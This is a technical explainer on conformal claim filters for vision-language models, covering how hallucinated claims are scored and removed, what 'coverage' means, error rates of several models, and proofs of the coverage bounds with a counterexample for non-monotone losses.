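# Checking the promised coverage of claim filters for vision-language models

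## What claim filtering is and what coverage means

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes an image and a written prompt and produces text, such as a description of a photograph. These descriptions often contain statements that the image does not support. Claim filtering removes such statements after the model has written them. A program splits the description into short, separately checkable statements (claims), scores each one on how well the image supports it, and deletes those that score below a cut-off. A statistical technique called conformal prediction uses labelled examples to set the cut-off so that the filter meets a promise chosen by the user, for example that at least 90% of filtered descriptions contain no false claim.

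Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) first applied the method to text in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, using answers written by GPT-4, including short biographies of real people. Filtering raised the share of biographies without a false statement from roughly a quarter to about 80% and kept around half of the original claims. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) extended the method to images in *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models* and called it ConfLVLM. They tested it on more than 81,000 claims that eight models made about everyday photographs, chest X-rays and scanned invoices.

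### From an image to a false statement

*Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a survey by Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), describes a common three-part design for vision-language models. An image encoder turns the picture into numerical features, a trained interface converts those features into input for a language model, and the language model writes the reply. LLaVA-1.5, an open model used throughout this research, takes its encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions.

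The language model receives a row of visual tokens along with the tokens of the prompt (a token is a word or a piece of one). It then adds one token at a time. Each new token depends on the image, the prompt and everything the model has written so far. For a response $Y = [y_1, \dots, y_m]$, a prompt $X$ and visual tokens $V$, the probability of the whole response is

$$p(Y \mid X, V) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} p(y_j \mid X, V, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}).$$

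No step in this procedure checks a finished sentence against the picture, and language patterns can outweigh the visual evidence. For example, a model shown a lemon and an eggplant may call the lemon purple because "purple" is so strongly associated with "eggplant" (Park, Kim and Kim, 2025, *HalLoc*).

Researchers call a statement that doesn't match the image a hallucination, and they usually distinguish errors about objects, attributes and relations. For example, a photograph might show a dog asleep on a wooden bench and a green bicycle leaning against a tree behind the bench. A description that adds a man beside the dog contains an object hallucination. Calling the bicycle red is an attribute hallucination. Saying the bicycle is on top of the bench is a relation hallucination, because both objects are in the photograph but not in that arrangement. The exact categories vary. Bai and colleagues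 count a wrong number of objects as an attribute error, while Park and colleagues add a fourth type for errors about the scene as a whole, such as describing sunny weather in a picture of rain.

Omissions normally do not count as hallucinations. Bai and colleagues point to evidence that human judges care more about whether a description is correct than about how specific it is. Ignoring omissions matters greatly for filtering, because a measure that looks only at errors does not penalize a filter for deleting true claims.

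### One description through the filter

Suppose a model describes the photograph of the dog, and its unfiltered response is "A dog is asleep on a wooden bench. Behind the bench stands a tree with a red bicycle leaning against it, and a man is sitting beside the dog."

A language model now splits the response into claims. In their prompt for this step, Li and colleagues ask for independent, self-contained claims in short sentences, so that a judge can check each one alone. The filter then gives every claim a confidence score, which can come from the vision-language model's token probabilities or from a separate model such as CLIP. It keeps the claims that score above a threshold, written τ. The scores in this example are invented.

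| Claim | Score | Label | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog is asleep on a bench. | 0.92 | true | kept | kept |
| The bench is wooden. | 0.86 | true | kept | kept |
| A red bicycle leans against a tree. | 0.74 | false (attribute) | kept | removed |
| A tree stands behind the bench. | 0.58 | true | kept | removed |
| A man is sitting beside the dog. | 0.35 | false (object) | removed | removed |

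The lower threshold removes the false claim about the man but keeps the one about the red bicycle. The higher threshold removes both, but it also removes the true claim about the tree. No threshold can remove both errors and keep the tree, because the false claim about the bicycle scores higher than the true claim about the tree. A better confidence score would rank the tree claim above the bicycle claim, so the filter could remove both errors without deleting the tree.

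In the last step, a language model merges the surviving claims into text. At τ = 0.8 the user reads, "A dog is asleep on a wooden bench." Li and colleagues prompt the model to reuse the original words and add no new claims. The labels apply to the separate claims, so a guarantee about the claims carries over to the final text only if merging doesn't change their content. Mohri and Hashimoto explicitly assume that it doesn't, and suggest showing users the list of claims next to the merged text so they can check.

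### Loss, tolerance and target

Whether a filtered response is good enough depends on its loss, which measures its total error. For everyday photographs, Li and colleagues add 3 for each error about which objects are present and 1 for each error of another kind, because they consider inventing an object typically more harmful. The unfiltered description of the dog therefore has a loss of 4. The filter reduces this to 1 at τ = 0.5 and to 0 at τ = 0.8. Other tasks need different weights. For invoices, a wrong amount or date adds 3, a misread field or item adds 2, and a spelling mistake adds 1.

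The error tolerance, written λ, is the largest loss a response may have and still count as acceptable. With λ = 0, a single false claim makes a response unacceptable, so only the higher threshold gives an acceptable description of the dog. With λ = 1, the error about the red bicycle is allowed, so both thresholds give an acceptable description. A tolerance of 3 would allow one invented object or three smaller errors.

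Users also choose a target, written 1 − α, for the share of responses that must be acceptable. An α of 0.1 means a target of 90%. The target limits how often the error within a response may exceed the tolerance.

To find a threshold that meets the target, the filter needs a calibration set of responses whose claims are already labeled true or false. Li and colleagues used 400 responses in their tests on photographs. For each response, the procedure finds the response threshold, which is the lowest threshold at which the remaining claims are within the tolerance. In the dog example with λ = 0, the response threshold is 0.74, the score of the bicycle claim, because the filter keeps only claims that score strictly above τ. Calibration then sets τ high enough that about 90% of the calibration responses have a response threshold at or below it.

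Applying results from the labelled responses to new ones requires an assumption called exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration examples and the new example doesn't change their joint probability distribution. The assumption holds if we shuffle a set of holiday photographs, label the descriptions of the first 400 and filter the description of the next one, but not if we calibrate on holiday photographs and then filter reports on chest X-rays. If it holds, a new response is acceptable after filtering with a probability of at least 1 − α, regardless of which model generated it or which score the filter uses.

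### Why an empty response counts as acceptable

At τ = 0.95 the filter would delete all five claims about the dog. Li and colleagues assign a loss of zero to such an empty response. They do not penalise a model for staying silent when it is uncertain, because their guarantee concerns false statements and leaves omissions aside. Mohri and Hashimoto reach the same rule through logic: a text that makes no claim follows from any set of facts. Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026), in *IntroConformal*, keep the rule for a filter with a different promise, a limit on the share of false claims, and call it the selective prediction convention. (They also write λ for the threshold, which invites confusion with the tolerance.)

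Counting the empty version of a response as acceptable also ensures that every response has some threshold that makes it safe. Suppose a response's highest-scoring claim is false. Every non-empty version that the filter can produce contains that claim, so with zero tolerance for false claims, only the empty version is acceptable. Because that version is always available, calibration can reach high coverage targets even with a poor score.

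A filter may have to delete most or all of a description to reach its target. Li and colleagues applied their filter to several models' descriptions of one bathroom. At a target of 90% and zero tolerance, it deleted everything that Phi-3.5-vision, a small model from Microsoft, had written. It kept one of LLaVA-1.5's seven claims, that the overall atmosphere appeared "clean and well-maintained". Loosening the target to 70% and the tolerance to 2 restored mentions of a bathtub and a sink.

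Work on text shows that empty responses can account for much of a filter's measured coverage. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) examines systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. For GPT-4o-mini on one set of questions, with a target of 95%, it reports that 97.20% of filtered responses contained no unsupported claim, but only 10.80% of responses contained anything at all. The 2.80% of responses that failed must all fall within that 10.80%, since an empty response has no claims. So although the system met its target, about a quarter of the answers a reader would have seen included an unsupported claim.

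The discrepancy is not always that wide. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026), which covers similar systems, between 89.14% and 95.56% of the non-empty answers were fully supported at the same target. A reader cannot determine the size of the discrepancy from the overall rate alone. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) proposes also reporting the share of non-empty responses and a factuality rate that gives no credit for empty ones. The share of non-empty responses is 100% minus the abstention rate, which is the share of responses from which the filter removes every claim.

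### Two meanings of "coverage"

The word "coverage" comes from conformal prediction, where a procedure usually returns a set of possible answers. The set covers the truth if it contains the true answer. Mohri and Hashimoto treat a single text as the set of all statements that imply it. For example, the set for "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" includes every more detailed statement that places his birth there, including the true one, which names a farm in Hodgenville. The text is correct exactly when its set contains the truth. Deleting claims makes a text less specific and its set larger, so deletion can raise coverage.

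Li and colleagues measure coverage as the share of all responses, including empty ones, whose loss is within the tolerance. Coverage has only this meaning here, including in the promise of 90% coverage for a filter.

A second usage counts claims. It belongs to selective prediction, a line of research on systems that may decline to answer. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Again Before You Abstain*, define coverage as the fraction of claims that a system asserts, and pair it with the proportion of false claims among them. "Answer rate" is a clearer name for the fraction of claims kept. The two quantities move in opposite directions when the threshold rises, as the description of the dog shows with λ = 0:

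| Threshold | Claims kept | Answer rate | Loss | Acceptable? | Coverage of this one response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no filter | 5 of 5 | 100% | 4 | no | 0% |
| 0.5 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 1 | no | 0% |
| 0.8 | 2 of 5 | 40% | 0 | yes | 100% |
| 0.95 | 0 of 5 | 0% | 0 | yes | 100% |

Raising τ from 0.5 to 0.8 increases coverage from 0% to 100% and halves the answer rate. Raising it further to 0.95 removes the last two claims, both true, without improving coverage. With many responses, coverage and the answer rate change in smaller steps but in the same directions, because a higher threshold can never keep more claims and, under this kind of loss, deleting a claim can never increase a response's loss.

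Confusing the two senses of coverage leads to bad comparisons. Xu and colleagues found that a filter had to remove 82% of claims about the presence of objects to reduce the proportion of false ones to 5%. They call this a coverage of 18%. That figure is the share of claims kept, so it can't be compared with ConfLVLM's promised 90%, which refers to the share of responses that are acceptable. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* uses coverage in a third sense, the share of responses that are not empty. The description of the dog also scores 100% on this measure at τ = 0.8, but it scores zero at τ = 0.95.

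A prospective user of a filter with a promised coverage of 90% thus still has to find out whether coverage reaches 90% on images outside the calibration set, which confidence score achieves this with the fewest true claims deleted, and how far short of 90% the unfiltered output falls.

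## How often unfiltered descriptions meet the target

Without a filter, all four models that Li and colleagues tested on everyday photographs fell far short of 90% coverage. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, wrote a description free of false claims for about half of the photographs. The worst, LLaVA-1.5, did so for about one in eight.

### The images, the models and the errors

Li and colleagues assembled three test sets, made up of 500 photographs, 500 chest X-rays and 500 invoices. The photographs come from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects, and each shows more than three objects. The X-rays come from MIMIC-CXR, which pairs X-rays with physicians' reports, and each belongs to a different patient. The invoices come from SROIE, a set of scanned receipts from a 2019 competition on extracting information from documents.

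General-purpose models described the photographs and invoices in response to the prompt "Provide a detailed description of the given image." Medical models wrote the X-ray reports. One of these, CvT2DistilGPT2, had been trained on MIMIC-CXR, so Li and colleagues retrained it on data that excluded every patient in the test.

| Task | Models | Adds 3 to the loss | Adds 2 | Adds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
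| Photographs | LLaVA-1.5, Phi-3.5-vision, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, GPT-4o-mini | invented or misidentified object | – | wrong attribute, position, action or number |
| Chest X-rays | LLaVA-Med, CvT2DistilGPT2, MAIRA-2 | contradicts the physician's report | not in the report and implausible | not in the report but plausible |
| Invoices | LLaVA-NeXT, Phi-3.5-vision | wrong amount or date | misread field or item | other errors, such as spelling |

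A single claim can contain several errors. If a photograph shows two orange cats, the claim that one cat is orange and the others are black gets both the number and the colour wrong, so it adds 2 to the loss.

GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, labelled the claims, and its instructions were much stricter for X-rays than for photographs. For photographs, Li and colleagues told it to ignore minor differences, such as a slotted spoon described as a regular one. For X-rays, they told it to accept a claim only if the physician's report directly entails it. A correct claim about something the physician didn't write down therefore counts as an error, though it adds only 1 if it is plausible. This difference makes comparing error rates between the two tasks risky.

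### Coverage without a filter

At zero tolerance, coverage is 100% minus the share of responses with an error. The figures for photographs are averages over 50 random splits of the data into calibration and test images.

| Model | Responses with an error | Coverage | Percentage points below 90% | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 87.8% | 12.2% | 77.8 | 5.50 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 85.0% | 15.0% | 75.0 | 3.90 |
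| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 79.3% | 20.7% | 69.3 | 3.13 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.3% | 50.7% | 39.3 | 1.27 |

The models differ in how many flawed descriptions they produce and in how bad those descriptions are. Error-free descriptions have a loss of zero, so dividing the average loss by the share of descriptions with an error gives the average loss of a flawed description. This is about 6.3 for LLaVA-1.5, equivalent to two invented objects, and about 2.6 for GPT-4o-mini, equivalent to less than one.

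The shortfall is smaller if the user tolerates small errors. A tolerance of 2 permits two minor errors but no invented object. When Li and colleagues combined this tolerance with a target of 70%, their filter removed none of GPT-4o-mini's false claims, which implies that roughly 70% or more of the model's responses were acceptable as written. More than half of Llama-3.2-11B-Vision's unfiltered responses had a loss of at least 3, so its coverage at this tolerance is below 50%.

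For X-rays and invoices, Li and colleagues plot unfiltered coverage without stating the percentages, but they report a median loss of 7 for MAIRA-2, a radiology model from Microsoft. A report has a loss of 7 if, for example, it contradicts the physician twice and adds one plausible but unsupported finding. At least half of MAIRA-2's reports had a loss of 7 or more, so its coverage can't exceed 50% at any tolerance below 7. CvT2DistilGPT2 and MAIRA-2 did much better than LLaVA-Med, yet most of their reports still had very high losses. For invoices, Li and colleagues mention only that both models had a long tail of responses with high losses.

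### 87.8% of responses or 87.8% of claims?

Li and colleagues report in their results section and their table of response-level results that 87.8% of LLaVA-1.5's responses contain at least one error. Their abstract instead describes 87.8% as the error rate of the model's claims, which would mean that nearly nine in ten claims are false. The true figure is probably about one in three.

Li and colleagues do not state the share of false claims, but a baseline in the same paper makes it possible to work it out. To have something to compare their filter with, they deleted claims at random, each with a probability of 10%. They then reported two measures. One is the recall of false claims, $R$, which is the proportion of false claims that the procedure deletes. The other is the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, $P$, the proportion of deleted claims that are false. Random deletion ignores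 whether a claim is true, so the deleted claims are a random sample of all claims, and the precision should equal the overall share of false claims. Rearranging the definition of F1 gives this precision:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad P = \frac{F_1 R}{2R - F_1}.$$

For LLaVA-1.5, recall is 0.104 and F1 is 0.158, so precision is $P = 0.0164 / 0.050 \approx 0.33$. The same calculation gives the precision of the other models.

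| Model | Recall (random deletion) | F1 (random deletion) | False claims (derived) | Responses with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.104 | 0.158 | about 33% | 87.8% |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 0.102 | 0.145 | about 25% | 85.0% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.099 | 0.121 | about 16% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.106 | 0.070 | about 5% | 49.3% |

Because the shares are derived from rounded figures, the result for LLaVA-1.5 could be off by about one percentage point and the others by less. Averaging over test sets adds some further imprecision, but far too little to make the abstract's wording accurate. If 87.8% of claims were false, random deletion with the same recall would have an F1 of about 0.186, not 0.158.

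The conformal filter's precision provides another check. Atabuzzaman and colleagues report it as 34.3% for LLaVA-1.5, 25.4% for Phi-3.5-vision and 15.7% for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. A filter that deletes nearly every claim should have a precision only slightly above the overall share of false claims, and these values are consistent with this. They come from the same labelled data, though, so comparing them can reveal arithmetic errors but not labelling errors.

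Even the weakest model's claims are mostly true, and about 95% of GPT-4o-mini's are. The descriptions therefore contain far more true claims that a filter could wrongly remove than false ones it should remove.

### How a few false claims spoil many descriptions

A model can be right 95% of the time and still write a flawed description about half of the time, because a description contains many claims. Suppose each of $m$ claims is false with probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability that at least one is false is

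$$1 - (1-p)^m.$$

With $p = 5\%$ and $m = 13$, the formula gives about 49%, close to the measured rate for GPT-4o-mini. The 13 is illustrative, because Li and colleagues plot the number of claims per response but don't state the average. In their bathroom example, GPT-4o-mini's description contains 22 claims, for which the formula gives 68%.

By the same formula, a model whose descriptions contain 13 claims would reach 90% coverage without a filter only if no more than about 0.8% of its claims were false. That is roughly a sixth of the rate derived for GPT-4o-mini.

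Coverage at zero tolerance thus favours models that write less. By the derived rates, 16% of Llama-3.2-11B-Vision's claims are false, compared with 25% of Phi-3.5-vision's, but Llama's share of flawed responses is only about six points lower, probably partly because its descriptions are longer. Three quarters of Llama's responses contain at least ten claims, and it made 13 claims about the bathroom photograph, while Phi made seven.

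Real errors are not independent, however. In one test with LLaVA-1.5, Li and colleagues counted 788 claims in descriptions of 100 images, or about eight per description. With a third of claims false, the formula predicts that 96% of descriptions contain an error, but the measured figure is 88%. (For another check they report 1,182 claims for only 50 images, which is hard to reconcile with the first count. Using it would push the prediction above 99% and widen the gap.)

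One explanation is that false claims come in clusters. Li and colleagues show a description of a bedroom that yields three claims about people: there are two of them, one stands near the left side of the image, and the other stands closer to the right. If the room were empty, a single mistake would make all three false. Such clustering is expected from models that choose each new word based on what they have already written.

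Some images are also harder than others. If a model makes no false claims about half of the images, and 10% of its claims about the other half are false, its overall error rate is still 5%, but with 13 claims per description, only 37% of descriptions contain an error instead of 49%. Variation in length also lowers this share, because short descriptions contain no errors more often than the average length suggests.

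The same claim-level error rate is compatible with a wide range of coverage. If 5% of claims are false and every description has 13 claims, the share of descriptions with at least one false claim could be as low as 5%, if every claim in those descriptions were false. It could be as high as 65%, if no description contained more than one false claim.

### Newer models

The four models in the photograph test date from 2023 and 2024. Later models make fewer errors, but how much this has raised coverage is unclear. A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no published figure for how often newer models write free-form image descriptions without a false claim of any kind.

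The closest evidence for ordinary images is about single sentences. In *HalDec-Bench*, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026) collected detailed descriptions of 2,000 images, and human annotators marked each sentence as correct, incorrect or impossible to judge. Excluding the sentences that were impossible to judge, 6.5% of those written by GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, contained errors, compared with 26.6% for ShareGPT, a less advanced model. Errors were often subtle, and for many models the most common was a wrong attribute, such as a colour or texture.

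GPT-5's 6.5% is not directly comparable with GPT-4o-mini's derived 5%, so it does not show that GPT-5 is less accurate. Sentences in the benchmark average about 18 words and can hold several claims, and one wrong claim can make the whole sentence incorrect. The human annotators also had to check every detail, while GPT-4o was told to overlook minor ones.

Even so, an error rate of 6.5% per sentence is probably too high for 90% coverage at zero tolerance. If errors in different sentences were independent, 12.6% of two-sentence descriptions and about 49% of ten-sentence descriptions would contain at least one. Clustering of errors would lower these figures by an unknown amount.

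Published filter results put an upper limit on the share of false claims for two newer open models. Atabuzzaman and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B on COCO photographs and reported the recall and precision of several filters. Because a filter can't delete more claims than there are, the share of false claims can't exceed the filter's precision divided by its recall. The lowest limits are about 14% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B (0.135/0.959) and 8% for Qwen3-VL-8B (0.079/0.961). Both are again calculated from rounded results, on a test set of 100 images. They suggest progress over the older open models, but a rate of 8% would still put at least one false claim in many long descriptions.

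Some research measures errors over whole responses, but only errors about objects. The usual tool is CHAIR, a program that compares the objects named in a caption with those annotated in the image. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) uses it on 500 COCO images to find the share of sentences with a hallucinated object. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026) reports the share of responses with one, limited to COCO's 80 object categories. Subtracting that share of responses from 100% would give coverage if models never got a colour, number or position wrong.

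CHAIR also matches words without regard to context, so it both flags hallucinations that aren't there and misses real ones. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a caption that calls an empty park a great place for people to enjoy the afternoon, where CHAIR would count "people" as a hallucination. In descriptions by Qwen3-VL-8B, CHAIR also counted the colour orange as an invented fruit. But if a caption describes two people in a picture of one, CHAIR misses the invented person. A CHAIR score is therefore not even a reliable upper or lower limit on coverage.

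*HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) reports response-level error rates for newer models on chest X-rays. Wang and Li asked six models to describe all visible findings in 856 images from MIMIC-CXR. A program searched each reply for 12 kinds of abnormality and compared them with labels from the physicians' reports. It found an error in 86.9% of the replies by GPT-5.1 and in 95.7% of those by Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The remaining 13.1% and 4.3% are not coverage, because Wang and Li also count a missed abnormality as an error. They would fail a reply that invents nothing but overlooks a fracture, which Li and colleagues would pass.

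Normal X-rays largely remove this difficulty because they contain none of the 12 abnormalities, so any errors the program finds must be invented findings. On the 153 normal images, it still found errors in 54.0% of GPT-5.1's replies and 89.1% of Gemini 3 Flash's. These rates combine the open descriptions with answers to a yes-or-no question and to a request for possible diagnoses. Wang and Li note that the request for diagnoses may invite speculation when there is nothing to find. However, the program checks only for the 12 abnormalities, so it misses any other false claim.

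## Why a calibrated threshold reaches its target in theory

The coverage guarantee relies on a counting argument about positions in a sorted list. The argument comes from conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s. The argument doesn't work for every kind of loss.

### The response threshold

For one labelled response, let $L(\tau)$ be the loss of the claims that score strictly above $\tau$. Li and colleagues define the response threshold as

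$$S = \inf\{\tau : L(\tau) \le \lambda\},$$

where "inf" (infimum) means the greatest lower bound, here simply the lowest such threshold. In the description of the dog on the bench, the loss changes only at the scores of the two false claims, the man (0.35) and the red bicycle (0.74):

| Threshold | Loss |
|---|---|
| below 0.35 | 4 |
| from 0.35 to just below 0.74 | 1 |
| 0.74 or higher | 0 |

Raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 lowers $S$ from 0.74 to 0.35. $S$ is still 0.35 at $\lambda = 3$ because the loss jumps straight from 4 to 1. At $\lambda = 4$ the unfiltered description is acceptable, so every threshold works and $S = -\infty$. At zero tolerance, $S$ is the score of the highest-scoring false claim, or $-\infty$ if there is none.

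### An example with nine responses

To calibrate the filter, a developer computes $S$ for each of $n$ labelled responses, sorts the values and sets the threshold $\hat\tau$ to the $k$-th smallest, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose there are nine labelled responses, the tolerance is zero and the target is 80%, so $\alpha = 0.2$ and $k = \lceil 10 \times 0.8 \rceil = 8$. The sorted values, which are invented, are:

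| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $S$ | −∞ | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.74 | **0.81** | 0.88 |

The response in position 1 contains no false claim, and the one in position 7 is the description of the dog. The eighth smallest value is 0.81, so $\hat\tau = 0.81$.

A tenth, unlabelled response describes a kitchen and makes four claims: a kettle stands on the stove (score 0.90), the cabinets are white (0.84), two mugs hang on the wall (0.77) and a cat is sitting on the counter (0.61). The filter keeps the claims about the kettle and the cabinets, which score above 0.81. If only the claim about the cat is false, the response threshold is 0.61. This is below 0.81, so the filtered text is acceptable, though it has lost a true claim about the mugs. If the cabinets are grey, the response threshold is 0.84, so the filter has kept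 a false claim and the filtered text is unacceptable.

The "+1" in the formula counts the new response along with the calibration responses. With the 400 calibration responses that Li and colleagues used and a target of 90%, $k$ is 361. Taking the 360th value, which is 90% of 400, would guarantee coverage of only 360/401, or 89.8%.

The formula also sets a minimum size for the calibration set. With nine responses and a target of 95%, $k$ is 10. There is no tenth value, so the developer could keep the guarantee only by deleting every claim. The minimum is 19 labelled responses for a target of 95% and 99 for a target of 99%.

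### The lower bound

The kitchen description also has a response threshold, though nobody has computed it. If the ten responses are exchangeable, this threshold is equally likely to take any of the ten positions when all ten thresholds are sorted. The filtered description is acceptable if its threshold is among the eight smallest, which happens with probability 8/10.

The general proof has the same structure. Call the calibration values $S_1, \dots, S_n$ and the new one $S_{n+1}$. The same procedure produces every value from a response's own claims, scores and labels, so if the responses are exchangeable, the values are too. The new value is at or below $\hat\tau$ exactly when fewer than $k$ calibration values lie strictly below it. In any list of $n+1$ numbers, at least $k$ entries have fewer than $k$ others strictly below them, namely the $k$ smallest. Since the new value is equally likely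 to be any entry in the list,

$$P(S_{n+1} \le \hat\tau) \ge \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

At $\tau = S_{n+1}$, the new response's loss is within the tolerance. Raising the threshold from there to $\hat\tau$ can only delete more claims. If the loss is monotone, meaning that deleting a claim never increases it, the loss is still within the tolerance at $\hat\tau$. Coverage is therefore at least $1 - \alpha$.

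### The upper bound

If no two of the $n+1$ values are equal, exactly $k$ entries in the list have fewer than $k$ others below them, so the probability that $S_{n+1} \le \hat\tau$ is exactly $k/(n+1)$. Rounding up adds less than 1 to $k$, which gives

$$\frac{k}{n+1} < 1 - \alpha + \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

A response whose $S$ is above $\hat\tau$ can't be acceptable at $\hat\tau$, because $S$ is a lower bound on all the thresholds that make it acceptable. Coverage is therefore no higher than the probability that $S_{n+1} \le \hat\tau$, and

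$$1 - \alpha \;\le\; \text{coverage} \;\le\; 1 - \alpha + \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

With 400 calibration responses and a target of 90%, the upper limit on coverage is 90.25%, and the exact value without ties is 361/401, or about 90.02%. Coverage therefore can't be much higher than the user asked for, though the filter may still delete nearly everything. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives a compact proof of both bounds on the rank, and credits the lower one to Vovk and colleagues and the upper one to later work by Lei and colleagues.

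### Why a useless score still works

The proof does not require true claims to get high scores. If a bad scoring function gives false claims high scores, the calibration values rise, and so does the threshold. The filter then deletes more claims, and coverage stays on target.

Mohri and Hashimoto include random scores as a baseline, which makes it easy to calculate what share of true claims a filter would lose with uninformative scores. About 49.3% of GPT-4o-mini's unfiltered descriptions contain an error. Suppose each of these contains exactly one false claim, and every claim gets a random score between 0 and 1. To reach 90% coverage, the filter has to remove the false claim from about 80% of the flawed descriptions. Since the scores are unrelated to whether a claim is true, it also deletes about 80% of the true claims.

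An even worse score gives every claim the same value, say 0.5. Every response with an error then has $S = 0.5$. If enough calibration responses contain errors, $\hat\tau$ is also 0.5. In that case no claim scores strictly above the threshold, so the filter deletes every claim and coverage is 100%.

In the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) prove the general result for any score function but call the choice of score the most important decision in practice.

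The developer has to fix the score before looking at the calibration labels. In an exercise, Angelopoulos and colleagues ask readers to explain why the guarantee fails if someone compares two models on the calibration set and keeps the one with the smaller error. That model was chosen to suit the calibration examples, so a new example is no longer interchangeable with them. For the same reason, a developer who wants to try five confidence scores and keep the one that deletes the fewest claims should compare them on separate labelled responses.

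### Which bound needs a monotone loss

With the definition of $S$ that Li and colleagues use in the theorem behind ConfLVLM, the lower bound needs a monotone loss. The upper bound holds for any loss but requires that there are no ties. Their theorem mistakenly requires a monotone loss only for the upper bound.

A counterexample shows how badly the lower bound can fail. Suppose the loss is the share of kept claims that are false. This loss is not monotone, because deleting a true claim increases it if any false claims remain. Let the tolerance be 0.4 and the target 80%, and consider two descriptions. The first describes a harbour in four claims, scored 0.90 (false), 0.80 (true), 0.70 (true) and 0.20 (false). The second describes an office in two, scored 0.95 (true) and 0.85 (false).

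| Threshold | Loss, harbour | Loss, office |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 to just below 0.70 | **0.33** | 0.50 |
| 0.70 to just below 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 to just below 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.85 to just below 0.90 | 1.00 | **0** |
| 0.90 to just below 0.95 | 0 (empty) | 0 |

The lowest acceptable threshold, in bold, is 0.20 for the harbour and 0.85 for the office. Suppose that 70% of all responses resemble the harbour description and 30% the office description, and that the scores differ slightly so that no two values tie. In a large calibration set, the harbour values fill the lowest 70% of the sorted list. The 80% mark falls a third of the way into the office values, so $\hat\tau$ is about 0.85.

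As expected from the counting argument, 80% of new responses have a response threshold at or below $\hat\tau$. But at 0.85 every harbour description keeps only its top claim, which is false. Two thirds of the office descriptions also keep their false claim, because their response thresholds are slightly above $\hat\tau$. Only the remaining third of the office descriptions are acceptable, so coverage is 10% instead of 80%.

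Mohri and Hashimoto avoid this problem with a stricter definition. In the notation used here, it is

$$S' = \inf\{\tau : L(\tau') \le \lambda \text{ for every } \tau' \ge \tau\}.$$

A threshold now counts as safe only if all higher thresholds are safe too. For the harbour description, $S'$ is 0.90 rather than 0.20. The 80% mark then falls among the harbour values, at about 0.90. All the office descriptions pass, and five sevenths of the harbour descriptions pass because they are empty, so coverage is 80%.

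With $S'$, the lower bound doesn't require a monotone loss, but the upper bound does, because a response can be acceptable at $\hat\tau$ and unacceptable at some higher threshold. Suppose the target is 60%, 30% of responses resemble the harbour description, and the other 70% have one true claim at 0.95 and one false claim near 0.50. The threshold is then near 0.50, where responses from the second group that make up 60% of the total are acceptable. The harbour descriptions are also acceptable there, with a loss of 0.33, although their $S'$ is far above the threshold, so coverage is 90%.

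Mohri and Hashimoto therefore attach their version of the condition to the correct bound. Li and colleagues build on that work and state a theorem of the same form, but they define $S$ without the requirement about higher thresholds, which probably explains the misplaced condition. Their 2025 version, published at the language processing conference EMNLP, has the same definition, theorem and proof. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès also omit the requirement about higher thresholds from $S$ in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024), but they assume throughout that the loss is monotone and that the empty response has zero loss.

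The misplaced condition doesn't invalidate the experiments by Li and colleagues. Their loss adds up penalties, so deleting a claim can't increase it, and they describe the loss as monotonic when they set up the problem. But someone who applies the theorem to a different loss, such as the average error per claim, can't assume the lower bound holds. Atabuzzaman and colleagues limit a loss of this kind, the share of false claims.

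*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) studies the same issue for a method that limits the average loss instead of the probability of exceeding a tolerance. The paper proves that a non-monotone loss can break the guarantee by an arbitrary amount. Its correction replaces the loss at each threshold with the largest loss at that threshold or any stricter one. When the loss is 1 for an unacceptable response and 0 otherwise, this is the same as Mohri and Hashimoto's correction.

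The repair can be overly conservative if the loss is far from monotone, and researchers have recently studied alternatives. Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, show that when a developer chooses among $m$ candidate thresholds, the average loss exceeds its limit by an amount on the order of $\sqrt{\log(m)/n}$. For 100 thresholds and 400 calibration responses, this expression is about 0.11, which is large compared with a limit of 0.1, although the order alone doesn't determine the actual excess. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) replaces monotonicity with stability, a more general property of the calibration procedure that monotone losses provide automatically.

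### Responses with equal thresholds

Li and colleagues and Mohri and Hashimoto all assume "without loss of generality" that all response thresholds are different. This assumption matters for the upper bound, because all responses that are acceptable without filtering have the same threshold, $S = -\infty$.

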